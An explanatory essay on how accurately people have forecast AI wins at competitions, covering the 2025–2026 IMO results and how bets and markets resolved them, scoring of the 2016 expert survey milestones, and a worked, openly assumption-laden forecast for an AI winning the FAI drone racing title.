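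OpenAI and Google had their proofs graded differently. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently and then agreed on the score. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, report that IMO coordinators, the olympiad's own graders, marked Google's proofs by the same criteria as the students'.

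A year later, two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (also known as RedNote), announced perfect scores, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks. The maximum score is 42, so the AIs could at best tie for first place, and a question that requires an AI to beat every contestant would still be open.

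### Which rules did the 2025 results meet?

The IMO Grand Challenge, a proposal for a contest between AI developers, had the strictest rules. The AI would receive each problem and give its answer in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Checking each proof could take no more than ten minutes. The AI would have the same time as a student but unlimited computing power. It could not use the internet and would receive no partial credit. Its developers would have to release it as open source before the first day of the olympiad.

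Neither company's model met these rules. Thaman (2025) started a thread on the challenge's forum, *gdm claims gold medal*, and pointed out that Google's model was proprietary and did not use Lean. Another member suggested relaxing both requirements, now that the organisers were inviting AI companies to take part. Thaman replied that nobody could waive agreed criteria afterwards. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician on the challenge's committee, wrote that the challenge was always meant to require open source and computer-checked proofs.

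Harmonic, a start-up, published Lean proofs for five of the six problems in 2025. That would meet one of the conditions, but Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* says that such systems still needed days.

The AIMO Prize, which the trading firm XTX Markets launched in November 2023, has almost the opposite rule on format. According to its *About the Prize*, an AI has to read the problems as students do and write solutions that an expert panel can grade. The $5 million grand prize goes to the first AI to perform at gold standard in a competition that the organisers have approved, and its developers must have shared it publicly by the time of the award. The Grand Challenge asks for publication before the olympiad, but a company that publishes its model afterwards might still qualify for the AIMO Prize.

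Polymarket, a prediction market, tied its question to these two competitions. The first sentence of *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* says the market will resolve to Yes if any AI gets a gold medal at the IMO by the end of the year, but the rules then name the Grand Challenge and the AIMO Prize as the sources for settling it. The market's 929 traders traded about $1 million. Months after both companies had announced gold-level scores, the last trades priced No at 99.9 cents on the dollar, though anyone who had read only the title and the first sentence would have expected Yes. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* also relied on the Grand Challenge's committee and XTX Markets to verify the result.

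The market on the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet would resolve to Yes if either bettor acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Yudkowsky had noticed the Grand Challenge's open-source rule in 2021, called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle", and limited his forecast to whether the technical capability would exist. Christiano did not insist on the rule either, and accepted proofs in Lean or in ordinary language. After the July announcements, the market resolved to Yes with Christiano's confirmation, according to a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

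Another Manifold question, *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025), resolved the opposite way within days, to No on 29 July. It required evidence that people outside the company had been able to run the model. OpenAI had said it would not release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months, and Google planned to give its model first to a group of trusted testers.

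| Question | Condition | Outcome after the July 2025 results |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano–Yudkowsky bet | AI built before the olympiad, human time limits | Yes |
| Persuasion tournament | Gold-level performance | Forecasting Research Institute counted it as achieved |
| Manifold, publicly accessible AI | Outsiders can run the model | No |
| Metaculus, publicly available language model | Public access | Still open in November 2025 |
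| Metaculus, open-source AI | Open source | Still open in November 2025 |
| IMO Grand Challenge | Lean proofs, open source before the olympiad | Not met |
| AIMO Prize, grand prize | Approved competition, public sharing | Not met |
| Polymarket, 2025 | A win in either of the previous two | No at 99.9 cents |

Requiring the model to be open source moved the median forecast back by about five months. In July 2025, the page for Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize* (2023) gave a median date of 10 January 2026 for a publicly available model and 21 June 2026 for an open-source one. For the AIMO grand prize, forecasters gave a 17% chance to 2025, 32% to 2026, 23.8% to 2027 and 35.8% to 2028 or later. These probabilities add up to about 109%, so at least one of them was too high.

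Despite the gold results, by November 2025 the two median dates had moved later, to 24 July 2026 for a publicly available model and 28 August 2026 for an open-source one. An olympiad had passed without a qualifying entry, and the next one was in July.

The same distinctions applied to the perfect scores of 2026. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that RedNote promised to make its model open source "in the near future". Publishing the model after the olympiad would be too late for the Grand Challenge, but might satisfy the AIMO Prize's rule on sharing, though only if the prize's organisers had approved the competition.

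Polymarket opened a new market, *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, with the same two sources. In June, a month before the olympiad, Yes traded at 82 cents. That price looks too high, given that the gold-level scores of 2025 had not met these rules. Only about $6,000 had been traded, so the price may reflect little more than a few traders' opinions.

### Does a run after the event count?

The informatics question closed on 3 February 2025, almost ten months before the date the community had forecast, although no informatics olympiad took place that winter. It probably closed because of OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a paper from the same month. The paper reports that OpenAI's o3 model scored 395.64 points in a test on the 2024 problems, for which gold had required about 360.

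Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI* copied the outcome of the Metaculus question. A trader there pointed to this paper as the achievement and was surprised that nobody on the site had noticed it for a month. A late run could count under the Manifold rules because the AI had to be tested on the most recent olympiad, without having seen the problems, and until the summer of 2025 that was still the 2024 olympiad.

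OpenAI's entry in the 2024 contest itself had scored only 213. If the question had required an AI built before the olympiad, it would have stayed open until OpenAI's next entry reached gold level in August 2025. The forecast would then have been about three and a half months too late instead of almost ten. More than half of the apparent error came from a rule about late runs, which forecasters may not have considered when they chose a date.

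Traders on the mathematics bet argued about the same point in early 2025. One wanted to count a new model's score on the 2024 olympiad problems if the model had not seen them. Another replied that such a model would not have been built before that olympiad. Christiano ruled in Manifold's comments that only the 2025 olympiad would count. He has since said that he would have forecast about 10% instead of 8% if AIs had been allowed to attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year, and far more if any past olympiad had counted.

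The argument for late runs is that they provide information sooner, since waiting for the next olympiad can delay the answer by a year. A model is no better at solving a problem after the exam if its training data ended before the problem appeared. OpenAI says that o3's training data ended before its test problems appeared, and that it also searched the data for those problems and found none.

Once the olympiad's problems and solutions are public, a team can adjust its method until it works. Christiano therefore required that the software, the computers and the choice of settings all predate the olympiad. A company could let an automatic procedure choose among many approaches, but it could not make a hundred full attempts and report the one that succeeded. Christiano would trust a company that made its attempt within a week of the olympiad and showed no sign of adjusting its system, but he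 would be more suspicious of later attempts. A separate Manifold market, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, set a simpler limit, accepting any result that reliable publications reported within a month.

The 2025 problems soon tested these concerns. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, by Huang and Yang, reported a gold-level result from publicly available models that were made to check and improve their own proofs. The creator of the market on publicly accessible AI rejected the result, objecting that the researchers had given the model hints and sampled many solutions. When the site MathArena separately tested five leading public models on the same problems, none produced a completely correct solution to any of them. The market's creator offered to pay traders twice their lost winnings if a prompting method earned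 gold on the 2025 problems and then came close to gold in 2026 with the same models. The 2026 requirement makes this a good test because nobody can adapt a method to problems that do not exist yet.

Late runs are poor evidence for a first win, because the AI did not take part in that edition, but they are useful evidence for the capability date if the developers fixed both the model and the procedure before the problems appeared. The o3 result only partly meets that condition. Its training data ended before the problems appeared, and OpenAI kept to the limit of 50 submissions per problem. But the company chose its method for selecting those submissions after the olympiad, when it already knew how its earlier system had done.

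### Can a company grade its own AI?

Christiano was willing to accept a company's own marks if they looked defensible, because he thought graders seldom disagree about a fully correct proof. OpenAI published its proofs, so any mathematician could check them. Readers found their style harder to follow than Google's, but this didn't affect whether the proofs were correct.

In 2025 both companies scored exactly the gold cutoff, so losing one point on any of the five proofs would have meant silver. If each of OpenAI's proofs had a 95% chance of getting full marks from an official grader, there was only a 77% chance that all five would.

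Google's announcement quotes the president of the IMO, Gregor Dolinar, confirming the 35 points, so the score itself is hard to doubt. However, one of the olympiad's volunteer graders disputed how official such marks were. Without naming a company, the grader's blog post, *IMO 2025* (2025), calls claims of official grading "misrepresentations at best" and says that consulting a few graders is different from using a channel that all the organisers have endorsed.

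Dolinar confirmed only the answers. According to Scientific American, he said the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they had used, whether people had helped, and whether anyone could reproduce the results. This applies to Google as well as OpenAI. Official grading shows that Google's proofs are correct, but only Google has vouched that its system kept to the time limit and had no human help.

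Terence Tao, another Fields medalist, thought these conditions mattered more than the marks. In a post quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Tao imagined a team leader who gives students several days per problem, lets them work together, submits only their best answers, and quietly withdraws the team if none are good enough. Students who might not reliably win bronze under normal rules could then win gold. Tao declined to comment on any result whose method the company had not disclosed beforehand.

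OpenAI's informatics paper supports Tao's argument. Under the normal limit of 50 submissions per problem, the system scored 213, in the middle of the field. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, the same system scored 362.14, just above the gold cutoff.

The article that quotes Tao accepts the objections but calls them minor, because almost all students would score zero even with most of those advantages. That is a fair answer to the question of whether AI has become good at mathematics, but it does not help settle a bet with a sharp cutoff, where a small advantage can decide the outcome. For such a bet, a company's own grading is acceptable if the company publishes the proofs and the score is well above the cutoff. Undisclosed attempts are a more serious problem, because nobody can detect them by reading the proofs.

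The arrangements in 2026 dealt with part of this. AFP reports that the companies received the problems only after the students had taken the exam, and had to submit their answers within a set time. Xiaohongshu said that the organisers graded its solutions and that the rules strictly prohibited human intervention. The investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four other leading models and reported on LinkedIn that each had scored 42. His result suggests that full marks were no longer exceptional for AI, but a private test would not be strong enough evidence to settle most of the questions in the table.

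## How accurate have forecasts of AI victories been?

A few bets on one olympiad can't show how well people forecast AI victories. A better test needs many forecasts from the same group about events listed in advance. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) describe the best record of this kind in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* In May and June 2016, they surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. Of the 1,634 people they contacted, 352 (21%) responded.

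### The contest milestones of 2016

The survey had 32 milestones, and a random group of at least 24 people considered each one. The questions took the same form as in the 2023 survey. Some people named years for fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%), while others gave probabilities for fixed dates, and "feasible" meant that a leading laboratory could achieve the milestone within a year. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The median date is the date at which the average curve reaches 50%.

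| Milestone | People asked | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new levels of the video game Angry Birds | 39 | 2019 |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 37 | 2020 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | 24 | 2022 |
| Beat the fastest humans in a 5 km city race, with a two-legged robot | 28 | 2028 |
| Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | 42 | 2034 |
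| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 45 | 2050 |

These dates depend on how the analyst combines the answers. For poker, the median among people who named years was 2019, and the combined curve gives early 2020. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) combined the same answers differently in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* and got mid-2021. For beating professional testers at all Atari games, the combined curve gives 2025 and their method gives late 2033. An error of a year or two in a survey median may therefore come from how the answers were combined.

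### Which of them have happened?

Poker is the clearest forecasting success. Pluribus beat elite professionals in July 2019, within a year of the median forecast from the first two methods, although no AI has won the event itself.

The **Putnam** milestone has almost certainly been feasible since July 2026 at the latest. The indirect evidence for this is the two perfect AI scores at that month's mathematics olympiad. The 2016 median forecast was therefore at least 24 years too late.

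People disagree about whether the **StarCraft** milestone was feasible. AlphaStar reached a very high ladder rank in 2019, but the milestone requires beating the best players. The full wording, in Grace and colleagues' report on the 2023 survey, also specifies that the AI is "given a video of the screen", whereas AlphaStar received data from the game. Its defenders reply that the milestone was feasible even though nobody had reached it, because DeepMind had deliberately limited how fast AlphaStar could act, and a laboratory could have lifted that limit and added image recognition within a year.

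Go does not yet count as a success, though it looks like one, because the question allowed only about as many training games as a top professional plays. The question's estimates were 50,000 games for Lee Sedol and a hundred million for AlphaGo. Apparently nobody has made a serious attempt under the limit.

Respondents expected AI to reach the Angry Birds milestone first, with a 90% chance by 2022, but no program had beaten the best humans by 2023. The most likely reason is that no major laboratory tried, in which case the milestone may have been feasible for years. The 5 km race milestone was also unmet in 2023, but walking and running robots have improved quickly since then, so the 2023 result is too old to rely on.

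Experts who study these forecasts disagree about which milestones AI has met. Zhang and colleagues count the Atari milestone as achieved in March 2020, when DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human scores on a standard set of 57 games. Two other scorers still counted it as unmet in 2023. The milestone is worded as "all Atari games", which includes games outside the standard set.

### How to score a date

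A date forecast is really a curve that gives the probability of the event by each date. The simplest method is to choose one date, read off the probability, and calculate the Brier score:

**Brier score = (probability − outcome)²**

The outcome is 1 if the event has happened by then and 0 if it hasn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25.

A single date can be unfair to someone who was nearly right. Suppose an event happens in 2027, and two forecasters had given these probabilities that it would happen by the end of each year:

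| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 30% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% | 0.08 |
| Forecaster B | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 0.29 |

If they are scored only at the end of 2026, A gets 0.25 and B gets 0.01, so B looks much better. When the scores are averaged over all six years, A does better. Statisticians call this average the ranked probability score, and it is the better choice when the forecaster has supplied a whole curve.

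The main alternative to the Brier score is the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. It penalizes false certainty much more heavily. If an event fails to happen, forecasts of 99% and 99.98% have almost the same Brier score, 0.98 and 1.00, but their log scores are 4.6 and 8.5. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) recommends the log version for a related task, fitting curves to people's answers. With squared errors, one respondent's 90% became more than 99.9% on the fitted curve.

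### One verdict at a time

In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) reviewed all 32 milestones in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. The survey's definition of "feasible" allows a laboratory a year to build the system, so Levermore scored the forecasts for the first five and a half years. The respondents had expected about nine milestones to be met by then, and Levermore judged that ten had been, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15.

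The Brier score was initially 0.19. Levermore changed two verdicts after discussing them with readers on the Effective Altruism Forum. StarCraft went from met to unmet because AlphaStar had not beaten the very best players, and explaining a program's moves in a game went from unmet to met because ChatGPT could do it. These changes raised the score to 0.21.

StarCraft had nothing to do with the rise. Levermore rounded each forecast down to 10%, 50% or 90% (or up to 10%), and StarCraft's was 50%, which scores 0.25 whatever happens. The milestones at 10% are the ones that matter, since each of them adds 0.025 to the total if its verdict changes to "met":

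| Verdicts | Milestones met | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 10 | 0.19 |
| StarCraft changed to unmet | 9 | 0.19 |
| Explaining moves changed to met (revised version) | 10 | 0.21 |
| Good high-school history essay also met | 11 | 0.24 |
| All Atari games also met | 12 | 0.26 |

Levermore accepted soon afterwards that Microsoft's Bing chatbot could write the essay, though the chatbot was released too late for the February cut-off. Using Zhang and colleagues' verdict on Atari would then make the experts' forecasts slightly less accurate than answering 50% every time.

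With hindsight, giving every milestone the same 31% chance (10 out of 32) would also have scored 0.21. The respondents did have some idea of the order, because shuffling their forecasts at random among the milestones would worsen the score to about 0.27 on average. Levermore also tested whether they were too optimistic or too pessimistic overall. Multiplying all their waiting times by 1.5 worsens the score to 0.26, and dividing them by 1.5 worsens it to 0.29, so there was no sign of a general bias.

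For the six contest milestones alone, the score is 0.09 with Levermore's rounding. Reading the probabilities off straight lines between the given points raises it to 0.17, mostly because Angry Birds then counts as an 80% forecast that failed. If Angry Birds was feasible, the score drops to 0.07. The score therefore depends more on whether a laboratory could have won the Angry Birds contest, which none of them entered, than on what the respondents knew about poker or Go.

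### Impressive in 2016, poor in 2022

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, Scott Alexander at first found the experts' 2016 forecasts astonishingly good. By his count, they had expected six milestones too early and six too late. They had also predicted that AI would write passable school essays in 2023, the year he judged that it could. Only Angry Birds fell outside their 90% range.

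The balance between forecasts that were too early and too late is less informative than it seems. Counting every overdue milestone in his table gives eight that were forecast too early and six too late. But all six that were forecast too late had a median date of 2026, so in 2023 those forecasts could be counted as wrong only if the milestone had already happened. A forecast of 2020 could also be wrong because the milestone still hadn't happened. A count made in 2023 mixes forecasts whose dates had passed with forecasts whose dates hadn't, so it is safer to compare the number of milestones expected by a fixed date with the number that happened by then.

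Alexander's own doubts came from the next survey, in summer 2022, when Grace and colleagues asked a new group of 738 people about the same 32 milestones. By Alexander's count, nine of the milestones happened earlier than this group's median dates and none happened later. The respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening that early.

Some of those nine milestones had already happened when the survey went out. The respondents expected AI to reach the poker milestone in 2027, eight years after Pluribus. They may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, or taken "win the World Series of Poker" more literally. Alexander therefore looked at five milestones that ChatGPT met about three months after the survey closed. The respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years.

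He suspects that people choose a wait that sounds right for the difficulty of the task: about three years for easy tasks, five to ten for medium ones and fifty for hard ones. Someone who always says "six years" will seem accurate if the event happens to come six years later, but badly wrong if it comes next month. In the six years between the surveys, the median forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later, or half a year per year. For the six contest milestones, the same figure is about five years, so those dates receded almost as fast as time passed.

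### How the dates moved

The next table uses Alexander's dates for 2016 and 2022. The 2016 dates appear to come only from people who named years, which is why Go differs so much from the first table. The last column comes from Grace and colleagues, who compared the waits people gave in 2022 and October 2023.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Change in the wait by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
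| Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 1.0 years shorter |
| Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | 0.2 years shorter |
| StarCraft | 2020 | 2025 | 0.5 years longer |
| 5 km race | 2026 | 2032 | 3.5 years shorter |
| Go, limited training | 2024–25 | 2032 | 1.6 years shorter |
| Putnam | 2051 | 2027 | 2.9 years shorter |

The last two surveys were about 15 months apart, so if the expected wait shrank by 1.25 years, the expected date stayed the same. Only the change for the race was statistically significant, and with six comparisons, there is about a one in four chance that at least one would be significant by luck.

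The forecast for the Putnam competition changed most. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed 296 researchers in 2019, the median was already 29 years earlier than in 2016. They had asked when each milestone would be "achieved and made public", a harder standard than feasibility, so the shift in opinion was probably even larger. The median for Angry Birds moved later, from mid-2020 to late 2022. Of the 18 milestones they compared with 2016, 13 had earlier forecasts. Grace and colleagues also compared 18 milestones with 2016, using the surveys of 2022 and 2023, and found that 15 had later forecasts. The two teams combined the answers differently and asked different people, so neither count is good evidence that researchers in general had become more or less optimistic.

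Zhang and colleagues also scored the 2016 forecasts. The respondents had expected 3.9 milestones to be met by January 2022, with a 95% interval of 1 to 7, and two had been, poker and Atari. The forecast was a little too optimistic, but the result fell within the interval. Levermore counted ten a year later, both because the verdicts were more generous and because ChatGPT had arrived.

### Forecasts outside the surveys

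The earlier sections contain many forecasts. In this table, "too soon" means the forecaster overrated AI and "too late" means the forecaster underrated it, even if the forecast was a probability or a placing rather than a date.

| Forecast | Made in | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: computer chess champion by 1968 | 1958 | Champion beaten in 1997 | 29 years too soon |
| McCarthy: program beats Levy by 1978 | 1968 | 1989 | 11 years too soon |
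| Hitech's developers: chess champion by 1998 | 1988 | 1997 | 1 year too late |
| Berliner: chess champion beaten by 1992 | 1989 | 1997 | 5 years too soon |
| 43 experts and strong players: about 2000 | 1989 | 1997 | 3 years too late |
| Hsu and colleagues: perhaps 1992 | 1990 | 1997 | 5 years too soon |
| Coles's trend line: 1997 | 1994 | 1997 | None |
| Russell and Norvig: 1997 | 1995 | 1997 | None |
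| Hut: a hundred years or more for Go | 1997 | 2017 | At least 80 years too late |
| Ginsberg: Dr.Fill in the top 30 or so | 2012 | 141st | Too soon |
| Christiano 8%, Yudkowsky at least 16%: olympiad gold by 2025 | 2021 | Gold-level score in 2025 | Too late |
| Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6%: the same by July 2025 | 2022 | Gold-level score in 2025 | Too late |
| Metaculus: informatics gold in November 2025 | By early 2025 | February or August 2025 | 3 to 10 months too late |
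| Metaculus: best bot scores 57% as much as the top humans | 2025 | Over 80% | Too late |
| Metaculus: Mantic comes 11th | 2025 | 4th | Too late |
| Metaculus: 15% chance that a bot wins the cup | 2026 | A bot won | Too late |
| Metaculus: superhuman at Diplomacy by November 2025 | By 2025 | Still open that month | Too soon |

### Too soon, then too late?

The early forecasts appear too optimistic and the recent ones too cautious, but the evidence about the recent ones is weak. In six of the last seven rows, the forecast underrated AI. If each forecast were independent and equally likely to err either way, at least six of the seven would underrate AI about 6% of the time. But two of the seven concern the same olympiad result and three concern the same series of cups, so there are only four separate subjects. The forecasts lean too late on three of those four, and at least three would do so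 by chance 31% of the time.

The earlier and more recent forecasts also came from different kinds of people. Simon, Newell, McCarthy, Berliner and Hsu were building AI or chess machines, which gave them reasons to expect success. Most of the recent forecasts come from crowds on forecasting sites. Hut, an outsider writing in the 1990s, made a larger error than any of the builders, in the opposite direction.

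The kind of task probably explains the errors in these forecasts better than when they were made. In the 2016 survey, the same people predicted a win decades too late for the Putnam and too early for Angry Birds. Levermore's impression was that AI had advanced faster than expected in writing and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics. Laboratories put enormous effort into language models after 2016, which improved AI at mathematics, programming and forecasting, but hardly anyone with a large budget worked on Angry Birds. Recent forecasts that were too early tend to depend on someone choosing to build a system for a particular game, or on extra conditions such as an open-source release.

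Selection bias also exaggerates the recent pattern. Any forecast below 100% looks too low once the event has happened, and people collect forecasts about famous victories rather than contests that AIs kept losing. A list of milestones fixed in advance avoids this bias because it includes the ones AIs have not reached. By Levermore's count, 22 of the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey were still unmet in 2023.

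Milestones also tend to be reached together, because one new model can meet several at once. Suppose forecasters give each of five milestones a 10% chance. All five will happen one time in 100,000 if they are independent, but one time in ten if they all depend on whether somebody releases one very good model. ChatGPT alone caused several of the 2022 respondents' eight bad misses, so the eight amount to perhaps two or three separate mistakes.

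A single resolved question is weak evidence of how accurate forecasters are. If events they rate at 50% actually happen 70% of the time, it takes about twenty independent questions before the error is likely to be distinguishable from chance. Alexander cites a larger collection by the forecaster Vasco Grilo, with 1,373 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The community forecasts beat Laplace's rule of succession on both the full set and the AI questions. Their advantage was only about 70% as large on the AI questions, though that may only be because those questions were harder.

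## How would you forecast a title that no AI has won yet?

Drone racing is a good test case because autonomous drones have already beaten champion pilots, but none has won the official world title. Human pilots fly small multi-propeller drones through a course of gates, wearing goggles that show the view from an onboard camera. The FAI, the world air sports federation, awards the title at its World Drone Racing Championship.

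No AI had won the title as of December 2026. All four champions on record are people, and the rules exclude autonomous drones. The FAI (2026) sporting code, in force since January, defines the competitor as a pilot wearing goggles. It also forbids pre-programmed manoeuvres and any automatic positioning system. In June, FAI's events calendar listed no world championship for the rest of the year.

### Writing the question

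The criteria have to name the event, because several races have a claim to the words "world championship". A headline in the Delft university paper, Delta's *AI Drone from TU Delft outpaces human pilots at World Championship*, used them for a 2025 race in Abu Dhabi that FAI did not run. MultiGP, a large drone racing league, also has a world championship. These criteria avoid the confusion:

| Point | Criterion |
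|---|---|
| Event | FAI World Drone Racing Championship, or the event that FAI names as its successor |
| Entrant | A drone that no person steers or instructs between the start signal and the finish |
| Win | Sole first place in the overall individual classification, in races that also include human pilots |
| Rules | Whatever FAI allows that year; exhibitions do not count |
| Judge | The official results, as signed by the FAI jury |
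| If FAI ends the championship first | The answer is "never" |

### The record

FAI's *World Drone Racing Championship (WDRC)* lists editions in 2018, 2019, 2023 and 2024, with none from 2020 to 2022 because of Covid. Each edition had a different champion. In 2018, 15-year-old Rudi Browning of Australia beat 127 others and said that a lot of luck was involved, according to FAI (2018). Changhyeon Kang of South Korea won in 2019, according to AviationPros. According to FAI's results, Minchan Kim of South Korea won in a field of 120 in 2023, and Yuki Hashimoto of Japan won in 2024.

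The champions' race times are no help in judging an AI, because every track is different. Only races in which people and AIs flew the same track are useful:

| Date | Race | Human | AI | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2017 | NASA laboratory, against the clock | Ken Loo | NASA's program | Human, narrowly |
| December 2019 | Austin, Texas | 6 seconds | 11 seconds | Human |
| 2022 | Swift, on a research track | Best lap 5.19 seconds | Best lap 5.11 seconds | AI |
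| April 2025 | Abu Dhabi, knockout | Three champion pilots | MonoRace | AI, in all three heats |
| Published 2025 | Research hangar | Kim, average lap 5.80 seconds | Average lap 6.02 seconds | Human |
| January 2026 | Abu Dhabi, best of nine | Kim, 5 heats | 4 heats | Human |

The first row comes from Air & Space's *Human Beats AI in a Drone Race, But Just Barely*. For the second row, Lockheed Martin's *AlphaPilot AI Drone Innovation Challenge* confirms that the pilot and the AI flew the same model of drone. The AI came from MAVLab, a group at Delft University of Technology. According to Fortune (2019), it had just won a $1 million prize by finishing 25% faster than the next-best AI.

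Swift, a system from the University of Zurich, was the first to beat champion-level pilots head to head. It did so on an indoor track where its developers had helped train it using motion capture, fixed cameras that measure a drone's exact position. *On Your Own* (Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues, 2025) calculated the Swift lap times in the table from the published recordings.

That advantage was gone in the 2025 Abu Dhabi race. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes MAVLab's winning drone, which had a single camera and no outside help in finding its position. It finished two of its heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while the fastest human time in the tournament was 19.14. The victory was less clear than those times suggest, because none of its three opponents recorded a finishing time against it. In the final, the drone didn't record one either, so something other than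 a finishing time must have decided the result. Bahnam and colleagues call all three opponents world champions, but only one, Yuki, appears to match a name on FAI's list of overall champions.

The date of this race is easy to get wrong because the scientific paper came out in October 2026, eighteen months after the race, and Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* placed it in November 2025.

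Nine months after the race, a different AI lost to Kim. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, reports that the two were tied at four heats each when the AI drone, from the Abu Dhabi research team TII Racing, clipped a gate in the last heat. TII Racing had the fastest AI lap of the event at 12.032 seconds, compared with 12.832 for MAVLab, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026).

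The best AIs won seven of their twelve heats against top pilots over the two Abu Dhabi events, so the two sides were about level in one-to-one races by January 2026. AIs in general did worse than this, since two other AI teams lost their 2025 quarter-finals to people.

### The chance of entry

The entry factor e depends on whether FAI opens the championship and whether a developer then enters. FAI's definition of a competitor and its ban on automatic positioning keep AI drones out. Weight is not a barrier, since MAVLab's drone weighed 966 grams and FAI's limit is 1 kg. FAI (2023) based that year's championship on the same class of rules, and FAI used them again for the 2025 World Games, so the exclusion is not limited to one edition.

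None of the world championships in the earlier sections opened its human title to machines once the machines were strong. The world chess championship has stayed closed to them for the 33 years since FIDE restricted computers' prizes, and the drone championship has stayed closed for nine, assuming its first rules were similar. If we pool those 42 years, the rule of succession gives a 2/45 chance, about 4%, that such a championship will open its title to machines within any two years.

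The true figure is probably a little lower, because AIs now have their own competitions, such as the AI Grand Prix, run with the defence company Anduril. Defence Connect's *Anduril makes global challenge with fully autonomous drone racing tournament* lists its terms as no human pilots, identical drones and $500,000 in prizes. Drone Champions League, a partner in the event, planned a final in Ohio for November 2026 and later seasons in Asia, the Middle East and Europe. FAI is under less pressure to admit AIs if they can race elsewhere. On the other hand, human pilots still have a real chance against AIs, unlike human chess players. A 3% chance that FAI admits AIs before each edition is a reasonable compromise, but it is a guess, and anything from 1% to 10% would be defensible.

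If the championship opened, somebody would almost certainly enter. Troha (2026), in *Woodruff School Team Ranks Among Top 10 of AI Drone Competition*, reports that about 3,000 teams took part in the AI Grand Prix's virtual qualifying rounds. Few of them could build a competitive drone, but only one would need to. The forecast uses a 90% chance of entry, which is also an invented figure.

### The chance of winning

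Matching the best pilot in a duel is not enough to win a championship with 120 entrants. FAI's races last three laps and put several drones on the track together, and AIs are weakest when they race alongside other drones. MAVLab's drone could not detect other drones in 2025, and it flew into one in a race between four AIs. In a similar race in January 2026, only one of the four finished. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the TII Racing team, told Dajani that nearby drones can disturb an AI's sensors until it loses control, and that an AI can't recover from a crash as Kim did.

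Speed is a smaller problem. Bosello and colleagues tested an AI and three professional pilots on a track with motion capture. Using only its onboard sensors, the AI averaged 4.65 seconds a lap. Kim, the fastest of the pilots, averaged 4.71, and the other two averaged 6.51 and 7.71, so an AI that doesn't crash should beat most of a championship field. The pilots' drones carried lead to match the weight of the AI's computer, but they would not have to carry it at the championship.

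The crash record is a starting point for estimating w. In the hangar, where there was no motion capture, the AI crashed four times in 45 laps. At that rate it would crash in about 24% of three-lap races, compared with 9% for Kim, who crashed twice in 63 laps. Three of the AI's four crashes were collisions with Kim. MAVLab's figures are similar. One of its faster programs completed five of seven flights, and its most reliable one completed 88% of 43 flights but was several seconds slower.

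Suppose that an AI has to finish in the top two of four in five successive races, and then win a final between four drones. That would reduce a field of 128 to one champion. The format is a simplification, and all the chances in this table are invented:

| Level of the best AI | Gets through each race | Wins the final | Wins the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 70% | 30% | 5% |
| 2027 | 85% | 45% | 20% |
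| 2029 | 92% | 70% | 46% |
| 2031 and later | 96% | 85% | 69% |

The last column equals the first figure to the fifth power times the second. Reliability matters so much because one crash can end the attempt. FAI lets organisers use a double-elimination format, in which an entrant goes out only after two defeats. This would help a fast drone that sometimes crashes.

The forecast rounds these chances to 20%, 45% and 70%. A reasonable low estimate would be half of each, and a reasonable high estimate would be 90% from 2029 onwards. The long-run figure stays at 70% because FAI would be more likely to admit AIs if humans could still beat them.

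The last factor, r, is 95%, another invented figure. Because the test is an official classification, a dispute could arise only over something like a team member secretly sending instructions to the drone.

### From factors to dates

FAI has announced no schedule for future editions. Four championships in nine years is roughly one every two years, so the calculation assumes editions in 2027, 2029 and so on. That schedule is also an invented input. The calculation further assumes that the championship stays open to AIs once it has opened to them.

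For 2027, e is 3% × 90%, or 2.7%. For 2029 there are two ways for the championship to be open with no AI champion yet:

- It opened for 2027 and no AI won, which has a chance of 3% × (1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.95), or 2.5%.
- It was closed in 2027 and opened for 2029, which has a chance of 97% × 3%, or 2.9%.

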